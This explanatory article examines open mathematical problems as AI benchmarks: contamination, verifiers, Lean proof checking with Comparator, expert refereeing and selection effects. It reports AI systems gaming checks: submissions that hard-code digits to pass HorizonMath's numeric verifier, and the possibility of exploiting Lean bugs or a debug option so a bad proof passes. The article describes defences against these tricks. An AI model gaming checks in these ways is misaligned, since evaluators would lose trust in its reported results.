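# Unsolved problems as tests of AI capability, and the selection effects that distort them

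## Why test AI on problems nobody has solved

A benchmark in artificial intelligence research is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside researchers use to compare AI systems. In most benchmarks, the people who set the questions already know the answers, and the score is the share of questions a system gets right. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and MMLU of thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Since about 2025, researchers have also built benchmarks from open problems, which are questions with no known solution. Most of the problems in these benchmarks come from mathematics.

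An unsolved problem has no known answer that could appear in a language model's training data. Ordinary benchmarks lack this protection because models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. How much this advantage matters depends on how badly such overlap distorts ordinary benchmark results, and on some assumptions about the open problems.

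### How a test with public answers decays

A test is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, appear in the model's training data or in sources the model can look up during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes into training data: copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure, question-and-answer sets for the later stages of training, and deliberate inclusion by someone who wants a higher score. The first three can happen without bad intent. A paraphrase or translation can also give the answer away.

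In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models (models that have only been through the first, text-predicting stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited further questions from the same test, in order, with the right answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with the reference code, and 80% of GSM8K's questions with their answers. One of its recitations included the original's typo, "examble".

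To measure the effect on scores, Qin and colleagues recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. A model might have solved some of the recited items anyway, so ERNIE's 16.6-point drop is closer to an upper limit on the effect of the detected leaks than to an estimate of it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) isolates the effect better with a controlled comparison of two copies of a small model. One trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on slightly fewer examples that included three copies of each of six entire benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%.

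Across the 47 publicly released models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), contamination mostly raised all the scores together and seldom changed the ranking, though ERNIE looks like an exception. A contaminated benchmark may therefore still help in deciding which of two models is better, but it is a poor guide to what either can do, which is what people who test on open problems want to know.

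Public tests also get worse with age. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and flagged 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated. It also found that newer benchmarks were gradually appearing in recent corpora. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in public software. It became a standard figure in announcements of new models, but OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. The company explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it had tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. It compared this to letting students see the problems and solutions before the exam.

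A model with web access can also find the answers while the test is running. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that search the web in many steps on six medical benchmarks. For MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be found online. Their main agent scored 97.5% on questions where it opened a page containing the answer, compared with 87.3% on the whole set.

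Even an uncontaminated test becomes less useful as models improve. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that scores above 99% are now routine on MiniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems. Domain experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam to be about as hard as an exam can get, and the best score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UQ* that the harder examiners deliberately make their questions, the less those questions resemble anything a person would want answered. Private benchmarks address contamination by keeping their questions secret, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Another way to address contamination is to ask questions that have no answer key.

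### Conjectures, counterexamples and formal proofs

Every field has open problems, and Nie and colleagues collected some about mythology and science fiction. But most of the collections cover only mathematics, so a reader needs to know a few mathematical terms.

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers, as 28 is 5 + 23. Checking examples can't prove it, because there are infinitely many even numbers and a proof must cover them all. A single counterexample, an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, would disprove it.

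Proving a conjecture and disproving it with a counterexample are very different tasks for a machine. A counterexample is often hard to find and easy to check, which suits automatic grading, but it may not exist. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and built several of the tests that follow, gives this last point as its reason for leaving some tasks out in the launch post for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Mathematicians generally believe Goldbach's conjecture, so finding a counterexample is probably impossible, and we would learn nothing from a model's failure to do so.

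Mathematics more often produces proofs, which are harder to grade because mathematicians write them in prose for colleagues who fill in small steps themselves and sometimes overlook a mistake. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as that of the proof assistant Lean. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go, and the solver replaces the placeholder with a proof. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, and the benchmarks allow no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The kernel does not check whether the question was translated correctly into Lean, and people and AI systems still make errors in that translation.

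### The argument in two steps

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, argues for testing AI on open problems. The argument begins with the fact that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature, so a model has none to reproduce from memory.

Even when a problem has no complete published solution, the training data of any large model includes partial results, standard techniques and discussions of what has failed. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges this, and fairly notes that human mathematicians work from the same material. Adamczewski and Bloom use an idea from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who described degrees of contamination with prior literature. At one end, the model repeats a finished solution that is already in print. Further along, it recombines known results in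 a way that can amount to legitimate research. Experts may need time to judge where a given solution lies. Testing on unsolved problems therefore guards against the copying of a finished answer, but it does not make a solution original in any deeper sense.

Second, a solution to an open problem is itself a contribution to knowledge, so the evaluator does not have to infer from a proxy that the system could make one. The answer to an exam question is useful only as a sign of what the system could do elsewhere. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that a test made of problems with known answers is limited to what humans already know.

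*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) calls this second step the primary reason for such benchmarks and resistance to leaks a secondary advantage. That ordering seems right, because a well-kept secret exam also keeps answers out of training data, but only an unsolved problem can produce a new result. The two steps are not independent, however. If someone had already published the answer, the model may have copied it, and mathematics has gained little. If the problem was open only because nobody had worked on it, the model still could not have copied a solution, but the contribution may be slight.

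### Four premises

Solving an unsolved problem is strong evidence of an AI's capability only if four conditions hold, and each can fail: the problem is really open, someone can check the answer, the problem is hard, and every attempt is counted.

An "open" label on a list of problems is only a claim by the people who keep the list. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 problem records from 62 collections. They labeled a problem "open" if the original source said it was open on a given date, without checking for themselves, and marked 46% of the records "unassessed" because the status was uncertain. Nie and colleagues took only questions that had gone at least two years without any answer on the website where they appeared, but acknowledge that somebody may have solved one elsewhere. Once anyone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models can learn it or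 look it up, and the problem becomes an ordinary test question.

Solutions are difficult to check because there is no answer key. The collections ask for objects that a program can test, require formal proofs, or rely on human reviewers, and each method has its own errors. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because it had determined that its checking programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A system's failure to solve a problem may also not show any weakness, because some problems may have no solution of the form the test demands.

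An unsolved problem is not necessarily hard, though hardness is the premise that people most readily take for granted. A question can stay open for fifty years because strong mathematicians failed at it, or because it sat in an old paper that hardly anyone read. The difference is prior human effort, meaning how many people seriously tried, for how long, and with how many different approaches. Bloom, who runs the best-known list of this kind, has criticised its use as a benchmark, partly because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort already spent on them. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute to FrontierMath: Open Problems to estimate how many people have made serious attempts at each problem. In the first batch, the estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100.

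One genuine solution to a hard problem is enough to show that a system can solve such a problem. To estimate how often it can, one needs to know how many problems were attempted, including the failures, and it helps to know how many tries and how much money went into each. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about the usual evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A benchmark with a fixed list of problems can correct this if whoever runs it reports results for the whole list. Fixing the list also commits its makers to a view of which problems matter before anyone has solved them. Epoch AI describes FrontierMath: Open Problems as in effect a preregistration of how interesting its problems are.

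### The main collections

The oldest collection in use, the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), was not built for AI. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems over his career, and Bloom began cataloguing them at erdosproblems.com in 2023. Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind maintains, is a growing library of mathematical statements in Lean, both solved and open, drawn from Bloom's site and many other sources. UQ consists of questions filtered from a pool of about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites.

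FrontierMath: Open Problems draws its problems from the research of professional mathematicians, and HorizonMath, the benchmark of Wang, Motwani and colleagues, from the research literature. Both include only problems where a program can check a proposed answer. OEIS Open uses conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the unsolved Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult. OpenFrontiers pairs its large corpus with a small benchmark that mixes open problems with ones that people or AI systems solved during 2026, so that researchers can test whether a model rediscovers a recent solution on its own.

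| Collection | First released | Size | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problems website | 2023 | 1,217 problems, 652 unsolved (September 2026) | A proof or disproof, in prose or in Lean |
| Formal Conjectures | May 2025 | 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open | A proof or disproof in Lean |
| UQ | August 2025 | 500 questions | An answer that human reviewers accept, after screening by language models |
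| FrontierMath: Open Problems | January 2026 | 14 problems at first, 50 from July 2026, one since withdrawn | An object or algorithm that passes a program written for that problem |
| HorizonMath | March 2026 | 113 problems, most of them unsolved | A formula or object that passes an automatic check |
| OEIS Open | August 2026 | 492 conjectures | A proof or disproof in Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 68 conjectures | A proof or disproof in Lean |
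| OpenFrontiers | October 2026 | 12,151 records; benchmark of 200 problems, 90 of them open | For the benchmark, a proof or disproof in Lean |

These sizes change over time. HorizonMath had 101 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom described it. The figures for the Erdős site come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counted 1,221 problems by 17 October, 645 of them unresolved. Even that count is probably out of date, since OpenAI released more than 700 proofs the same month. According to Epoch AI's page for FrontierMath Erdős, those proofs settled many of the problems Bloom had picked. The counts also use different units. The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős correspond to 65 numbered problems on Bloom's site, because one problem appears as three conjectures and another as two.

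## How an answer is checked when no answer is known

A proposed solution to an open problem may be a proof in Lean, an argument in ordinary prose, or a mathematical object such as a matrix. The checks for these differ in what a pass establishes, the errors they are prone to, and which problems they allow a benchmark to include.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

The answer to some problems is an object that nobody knows how to find but that a simple program could recognise. Wang and colleagues call the difference in effort between finding and checking an answer the generator-verifier gap. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems rely on this gap and check answers with programs called verifiers.

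One of Epoch AI's problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) form one of order 2, since 1 − 1 = 0. For order 668, mathematicians write the condition as HHᵀ = 668I, where H is the table, Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any table of +1s and −1s this size gives the 668s on the diagonal, because multiplying a row by itself gives 668 ones to add up. Getting the zeros is hard, because every pair of rows has to agree in exactly 334 places and differ in the other 334.

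There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the table, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so no computer can try them all. A conjecture from 1893 implies that at least one works, and 668 had been the smallest order in doubt since 2005. Checking a candidate takes 222,778 comparisons between rows, or about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a new Hadamard matrix on X and credited three people and the company's model Claude. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking it on a phone with 20 lines of Python from an AI coding tool. Passing is as good as a proof, since one wrong sign anywhere in the matrix would make the check fail. The check does not show how the team found the matrix, though, and that is the complaint about the announcement that Nechita takes seriously.

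In other problems, the solver must beat a record. In one HorizonMath problem, the solver fills seven rows with six increasing whole numbers each, starting every row at 0, so that no difference between two numbers in the same row is repeated anywhere in the table. The best published table has 112 as its largest entry, and any valid table with a largest entry of 111 or lower passes. The program can confirm that a table beats the record, but it can't determine whether 111 is the best possible or whether the improvement took a new idea.

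### Passing without a proof

Most of HorizonMath's problems ask for a formula. Researchers can often compute a number as accurately as they like, for example from an integral, without knowing a short exact expression for it. One such number, from a calculation in physics, is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed that it equals Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The verifier evaluates the proposed formula and accepts it if the result matches a reference value, computed from the integral, to 20 decimal digits (or fewer, where the reference value is less precise).

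Two different numbers can share their first 20 digits, so Wang and colleagues treat an accepted formula as a strong conjecture until somebody proves it. They also give a derivation for the number above.

A check that compares digits is also easy to cheat. A submission can match the reference value without giving a formula, either by hard-coding the right digits or by computing the integral numerically. HorizonMath's rules forbid both. Its prompts reveal at most five significant figures, and a language model inspects each submission for hard-coded constants and other forbidden operations.

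That inspection changes the results considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol Max earned credit for 13 of the 113 problems, and the inspecting model rejected another 16 of its answers that had matched numerically. It rejected 50 from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool. The scores therefore depend partly on a language model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate answer.

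Epoch AI also accepts evidence short of proof, because requiring certainty would rule out many good problems. Its FAQ on the benchmark, *About FrontierMath*, gives the example of factoring certain large integers within a time limit. Mathematicians believe this is impossible without a general breakthrough, so a system that manages it has very probably made one, even though factoring a few integers doesn't prove a theorem. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer. Since no program can test infinitely many cases, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large integers for which nobody knows a construction.

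Proving that an answer is correct after it has passed a check can take substantial work. In one problem, the solver has to describe the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers by listing its generators and the relations between them. The 2-adic numbers are a number system built from the prime 2, and the group encodes all the ways of enlarging that system with roots of polynomials. According to Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, mathematicians already had such a description for every prime except 2.

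AI systems produced answers that passed the verifier. Epoch AI wrote on its problem page, *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2*, that these answers were likely to be correct but that nobody had yet checked whether the systems could prove them. The mathematicians David Roe and David Turturean started working on whether GPT-5.5 Pro could prove its own answer. The newsletter highlearningrate (2026) reported in *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* that Epoch AI marked the problem solved in July 2026, after Roe and Turturean had written up a full proof.

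Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that after the first solution, three more models passed the verifier in one or two of their four attempts. Epoch AI did not check whether these models could also prove the general result, so their passes are weaker evidence than the original solution, which a mathematician examined and planned to publish.

### Two verifiers that failed

Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers were unreliable. Both problems used a limited test in place of a general result. One asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, drawn on paper with crossings where one strand passes over another. Its unknotting number is the fewest crossings at which the upper and lower strands must be swapped to get a plain loop, using whichever drawing of the knot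 needs the fewest swaps.

A real solution would be right about every knot. Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* describes a verifier that ran the submitted program on 300 hidden drawings, each with at most 100 crossings, and required it to get all of them right within an hour. Epoch AI recognized that a system might pass by combining many ad hoc methods. The design probably made this easier, because the test could include only knots whose unknotting number was already known. The time limit could also have led the verifier to reject a real solution. An hour allows an average of 12 seconds per drawing, so a correct but slow algorithm would have failed, even though topologists would have considered it a major result.

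The other problem, from algebraic geometry, was to find a surface of a certain type with at least eight singular points (places where a surface isn't smooth). Mathematicians knew of examples with up to seven. The contributor really wanted a recipe for surfaces with as many singular points as one likes. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* describes a plan to respond to each success by asking for more points, and to take ten successes in a row as a sign that the system had found a recipe.

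Solvers had to describe their surface in one of three formats. In June 2026 Epoch AI noted that the verifier needed changes before it could handle one of them, and a month later it removed the problem. Until then, the verifier might well have rejected a correct surface in that format.

Epoch AI tests its verifiers on solved variants of the problems, and has people and AI models review the code. These checks catch ordinary bugs, but they can't show how a verifier would treat a kind of solution that nobody has thought of yet, which is what the benchmark is meant to find.

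### Tasks that may have no solution

A verifier that checks submitted matrices can't confirm that no valid matrix exists. If no Hadamard matrix of order 668 had existed, the verifier would have rejected every submission, and a system that worked out why none exists could not have submitted that result for checking.

Some current problems may be like this. HorizonMath asks for three 10 × 10 Latin squares, which are grids where each of ten symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. When any two of the three are overlaid, each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols must appear exactly once. No one knows whether three such squares exist. One of Epoch AI's problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and mathematicians have no settled view on whether that conjecture is true.

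An object can also exist but be too large to check. In a call for contributions, Epoch AI asks for verifiers that run on a typical laptop in under an hour. In 2026 it dropped an algebra problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

Epoch AI wanted the problems in its first batch to be ones that contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, but contributors were often very unsure about probabilities between 50% and 80%. When the set grew to 50 problems, Epoch AI combined "very rough guesses" about each one and estimated that at least 10% of them, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the verifier could accept.

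Between 5 and 20 of the problems may have no solution, and nobody knows which. A system that solved every solvable problem would stop at a score between 60% and 90%, which from outside would look the same as reaching the limit of its ability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who helped choose the problems, writes in the editors' commentary on Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated." Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this set, so the unknown ceiling mostly affects how to interpret failures. A single failure on a problem that may have no solution is very weak evidence about a model's ability.

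An AI system can also get credit, though more slowly, for showing that a task is impossible. Epoch AI will mark the problem as solved by AI if mathematicians accept a proof that the required object doesn't exist, and an AI system produced most of that proof.

### Formal proofs and the Comparator program

Formal Conjectures and FrontierMath Erdős use Lean, which can check a proof that something does not exist just as well as a proof that it does. In FrontierMath Erdős, the solver may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task.

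Problem 74 on the Erdős list shows the difference between checking an example and checking a proof. It asks how many colours are needed to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it is very nearly two-colourable, however strictly one defines "very nearly". GPT-6 Astra proved that under a strict enough definition three colours always suffice. A verifier that accepted only an example of Erdős's network could never have settled the problem, because no such network exists. Lean could check the disproof, which is a statement about all networks.

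Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from given axioms, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture in their set could in principle be one of them.

Checking a Lean proof takes more care than running Lean and looking for error messages. A Lean file is also a program that can execute code while the computer processes it, and an AI agent with full access to its own machine can change the tools there. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept a proof only if it passes Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The examiners supply a challenge file that contains the conjecture, and the solver supplies a solution file that contains the same theorem with a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes what happens next:

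1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the code can write to only a few places.
2. It checks that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the theorem depends on.
3. It lists the axioms that the proof uses and rejects the proof if any of them is not on the examiners' list.
4. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again from scratch.

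These steps block particular tricks. If the definitions weren't compared, a solver could redefine "prime number" so that a hard conjecture about primes became trivial. The check on axioms catches a solver that declares the conjecture itself an axiom or leaves the placeholder "sorry" in the proof. The last step is needed because Lean has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's checks, so the examiners can't rely on a report from the solver's own copy of Lean.

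A pass then guarantees that the solver proved exactly the examiners' statement from the permitted axioms, provided that the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox all work correctly. But *Formal Conjectures* links to a discussion of a kernel bug, now fixed, that would have let a false proof through. Comparator can also run a second, separate kernel called nanoda, and a false proof would then have to pass both. The Lean project keeps a public "Kernel Arena" that tests such kernels on proofs they should reject.

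In an online discussion among Lean users in December, Rute (2025) said that AI systems had so far rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look good, but that this could become more common. Epoch AI assumes that Lean still has bugs but expects them to cause very few false passes. A more likely problem is that the Lean statement doesn't match the intended question. Comparator can't detect this mismatch because it uses the examiners' statement as given.

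Comparator's guarantee is also weaker when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge is to replace a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver could fill it with the conjecture itself, and the proof would be trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. The Lean documentation gives this example and recommends a further check, possibly by a person, for all tasks of this kind.

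FrontierMath Erdős avoids blanks by asking only for proofs and disproofs. One of its problems, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, asks for the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each number.

### Correct arguments that fail in Lean

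Lean has stricter requirements for a proof than most mathematicians do. In an ordinary paper, an author can cite a theorem from the literature without proving it. In Lean, the solver has to prove the theorem as well, unless it is already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The prose proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that formalising the result later took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. An attempt in FrontierMath Erdős ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. A model could find an equally good argument for another conjecture within those limits and still score nothing because it had not finished formalising it.

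Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. A score alone doesn't show how often this happens, because a model gets zero whether it produced no useful idea or reached its spending limit halfway through formalising a good one. The rules also give no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often treat such a result as settling the question.

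Epoch AI considered Lean for its earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and decided against it in January 2026 for three reasons. Many fields did not yet have their basic concepts in Lean. Even where someone could write the question in Lean, they might not be able to express the ideas needed to solve it. Lean had also been tested much less than ordinary programming tools, so models might find obscure bugs to exploit.

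By July Epoch AI had also said it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalise, since nobody can predict how much work it will take to formalise a solution that doesn't exist yet. Two months later it released FrontierMath Erdős, which uses Lean throughout. Bugs are less of a worry now that Comparator rechecks each proof, though Comparator still relies on the kernel. The 1.2 million lines suggest that the worry about the work of formalising was justified.

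### Expert referees

A proof in prose needs a referee, another mathematician who follows the argument and looks for gaps. Refereeing works for any kind of statement in any field. A referee can also judge whether an idea is new and whether the paper properly credits earlier work, which neither a verifier nor Lean can do.

Expert review is slow and expensive. First Proof, a test that uses mathematicians' own unpublished results, needed thirty referees to assess 39 submissions on ten problems, and the organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system. Referees may also disagree about a proof with a repairable gap, with one regarding it as nearly finished and another rejecting it. Language models could in principle do some of the reading, and UQ uses them to screen answers before people see them, but in January 2026 Epoch AI did not trust them to grade advanced proofs.

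AI systems can also write proofs faster than people can read them. Litt describes a flood of AI-generated mathematics, much of which nobody has checked. On 23 August 2026 Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that it can be covered consistently with complex-number coordinates. Many mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the question. Alpöge had used Claude to write the accompanying paper, which was nearly 100 pages long. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford University, complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written.

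In this case a computer could do part of the referee's job. The question was already in the Formal Conjectures library, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that by late October a Lean proof of that statement had confirmed the result. Mathematicians who want to understand why the result is true still have to work through an argument, and a Lean proof can be even harder to read than a badly written paper.

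The automatic methods also need human judgement. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand. Litt warns that some verifiers may measure something weaker than intended, or have a flaw that a model can exploit.

### How the checking method selects the problems

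Anyone who builds one of these benchmarks has to leave out the problems that the chosen method can't grade. A benchmark that relies on verifiers leaves out most of mathematics, because most open problems call for a proof of a general statement. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, and another of Epoch AI's editors, gives the example that a verifier could check a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof.

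Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems leans towards concrete objects, and so towards combinatorics and number theory, where such problems are easiest to find. It may leave out work such as building a new theory, where finding the right definitions is a large part of the achievement. Ideally, Epoch AI would have taken a random sample of all unsolved problems.

A general statement can be posed in Lean if someone can write it with the definitions in Mathlib or a few extra ones. Formal Conjectures adds 251 files of definitions and basic results to widen the range of problems that can be stated. Even so, of its 7,559 statements, 4,689 are labelled number theory and 2,372 combinatorics (a statement can have both labels), compared with 180 for algebraic geometry.

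Lean only partly explains this imbalance. About 69% of the statements come from two sources, the Erdős list and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and both consist largely of number theory and combinatorics. A Lean benchmark that drew on other sources could be more varied, but only within the subjects Mathlib covers. Refereeing isn't restricted by subject in this way, but the effort it takes keeps the number of problems small.

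The selection matters most if AI systems are better at checkable problems than at the rest of mathematics. Epoch AI warned in January 2026 that AI systems might be uniquely suited to such problems, in which case progress on its problem set would be weak evidence about other areas. Romik likewise expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects.

The results from FrontierMath Erdős suggest that current systems can do more than that. Besides the disproof of problem 74, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which states that every sufficiently dense network contains every possible tree (a network without loops) of a given size. No verifier could have graded that proof, because the conjecture covers infinitely many networks. But the result is still in combinatorics, and Epoch AI's verifiable problems and the Erdős list show little about how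 the same systems would do in fields that both mostly leave out.

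## Problems listed as open whose answers already existed

A problem whose solution is already in print is as contaminated as any old exam question, even if it is still listed as open. Checking a proof in Lean does not detect this, because Lean accepts a proof of a theorem from 1977 as readily as a proof of a new theorem.

### Ten solutions already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. GPT-5 had actually found papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom hadn't known about. According to The Decoder, Weil described the problems as "open for decades", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom quickly objected, and eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him calling the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

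Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the search, gave a fuller account the next month in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The search began with problem 339, about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct members of a set. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney thought the problem looked too easy to still be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, far too many to check by hand for one answer.

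Sawhney and Sellke then gave GPT-5 every problem on the site's open list and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more. Because the prompts asked for a literature search, the ten solutions were not evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new. The project also produced one new idea for problem 848, which settled the problem when combined with earlier suggestions from three commenters on the site.

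Some of the old solutions were hard to find. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. Most of the work behind that answer was in an earlier paper in German, and the reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical papers, overlooked the comment. The solution to problem 515 was a special case of a theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question.

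Bloom marked a problem "open" if he hadn't seen a paper that solved it. As Sawhney and Sellke put it, the label roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. It didn't mean that anyone had tried to solve the problem. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before he found a 1976 paper that solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

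### Aletheia's 700 attempts

A Google DeepMind team soon tried the whole open list again, this time asking for solutions. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The part of Aletheia that checks its prose proofs for mistakes passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts to review.

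Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues sorted these 13 by what they could find in the literature:

| Outcome | Problems | What was already available |
|---|---|---|
| Full new solution | 652, 1051 | No solution found, though 652 follows at once from known results |
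| New solution to one part of a problem | 654, 935, 1040 | No solution to that part found |
| Rediscovery | 397, 659, 1089 | A solution (nearly complete for 659) that people located after Aletheia had produced its own |
| Literature find | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | A solution that Aletheia itself located |

Eight of the 13 problems already had complete or nearly complete answers. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five new results would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

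Problem 1051 is the most substantial of the five. The question is whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … increase extremely fast. Aletheia proved that it must. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to extend the result into a research paper.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

The other 50 technically correct answers were mathematically meaningless because they depended on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. The usual cause was a technical term with two accepted meanings, such as strong and weak completeness. Bloom's site sets out which conventions apply, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases the problem statement contained a copying error or left out a condition, on the site or in Erdős's own papers.

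Problem 654, as listed, is whether any n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, must include one with nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by placing all the points on two crossing lines, which gives every point fewer than 3n/4 distinct distances. But Erdős had also posed a version in which no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia attempted that version too and got it wrong, so Feng and colleagues counted the result as a partial solution.

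Problem 75 asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours, although every finite piece of it contains a large group of points with no links between them. A different Google model answered a stronger version that Erdős had also posed, but people had to repair one faulty step. Feng and colleagues then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues. After consulting outside experts, they also discovered that the model had answered a misstated question. The site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had left out a limit on the size of the network.

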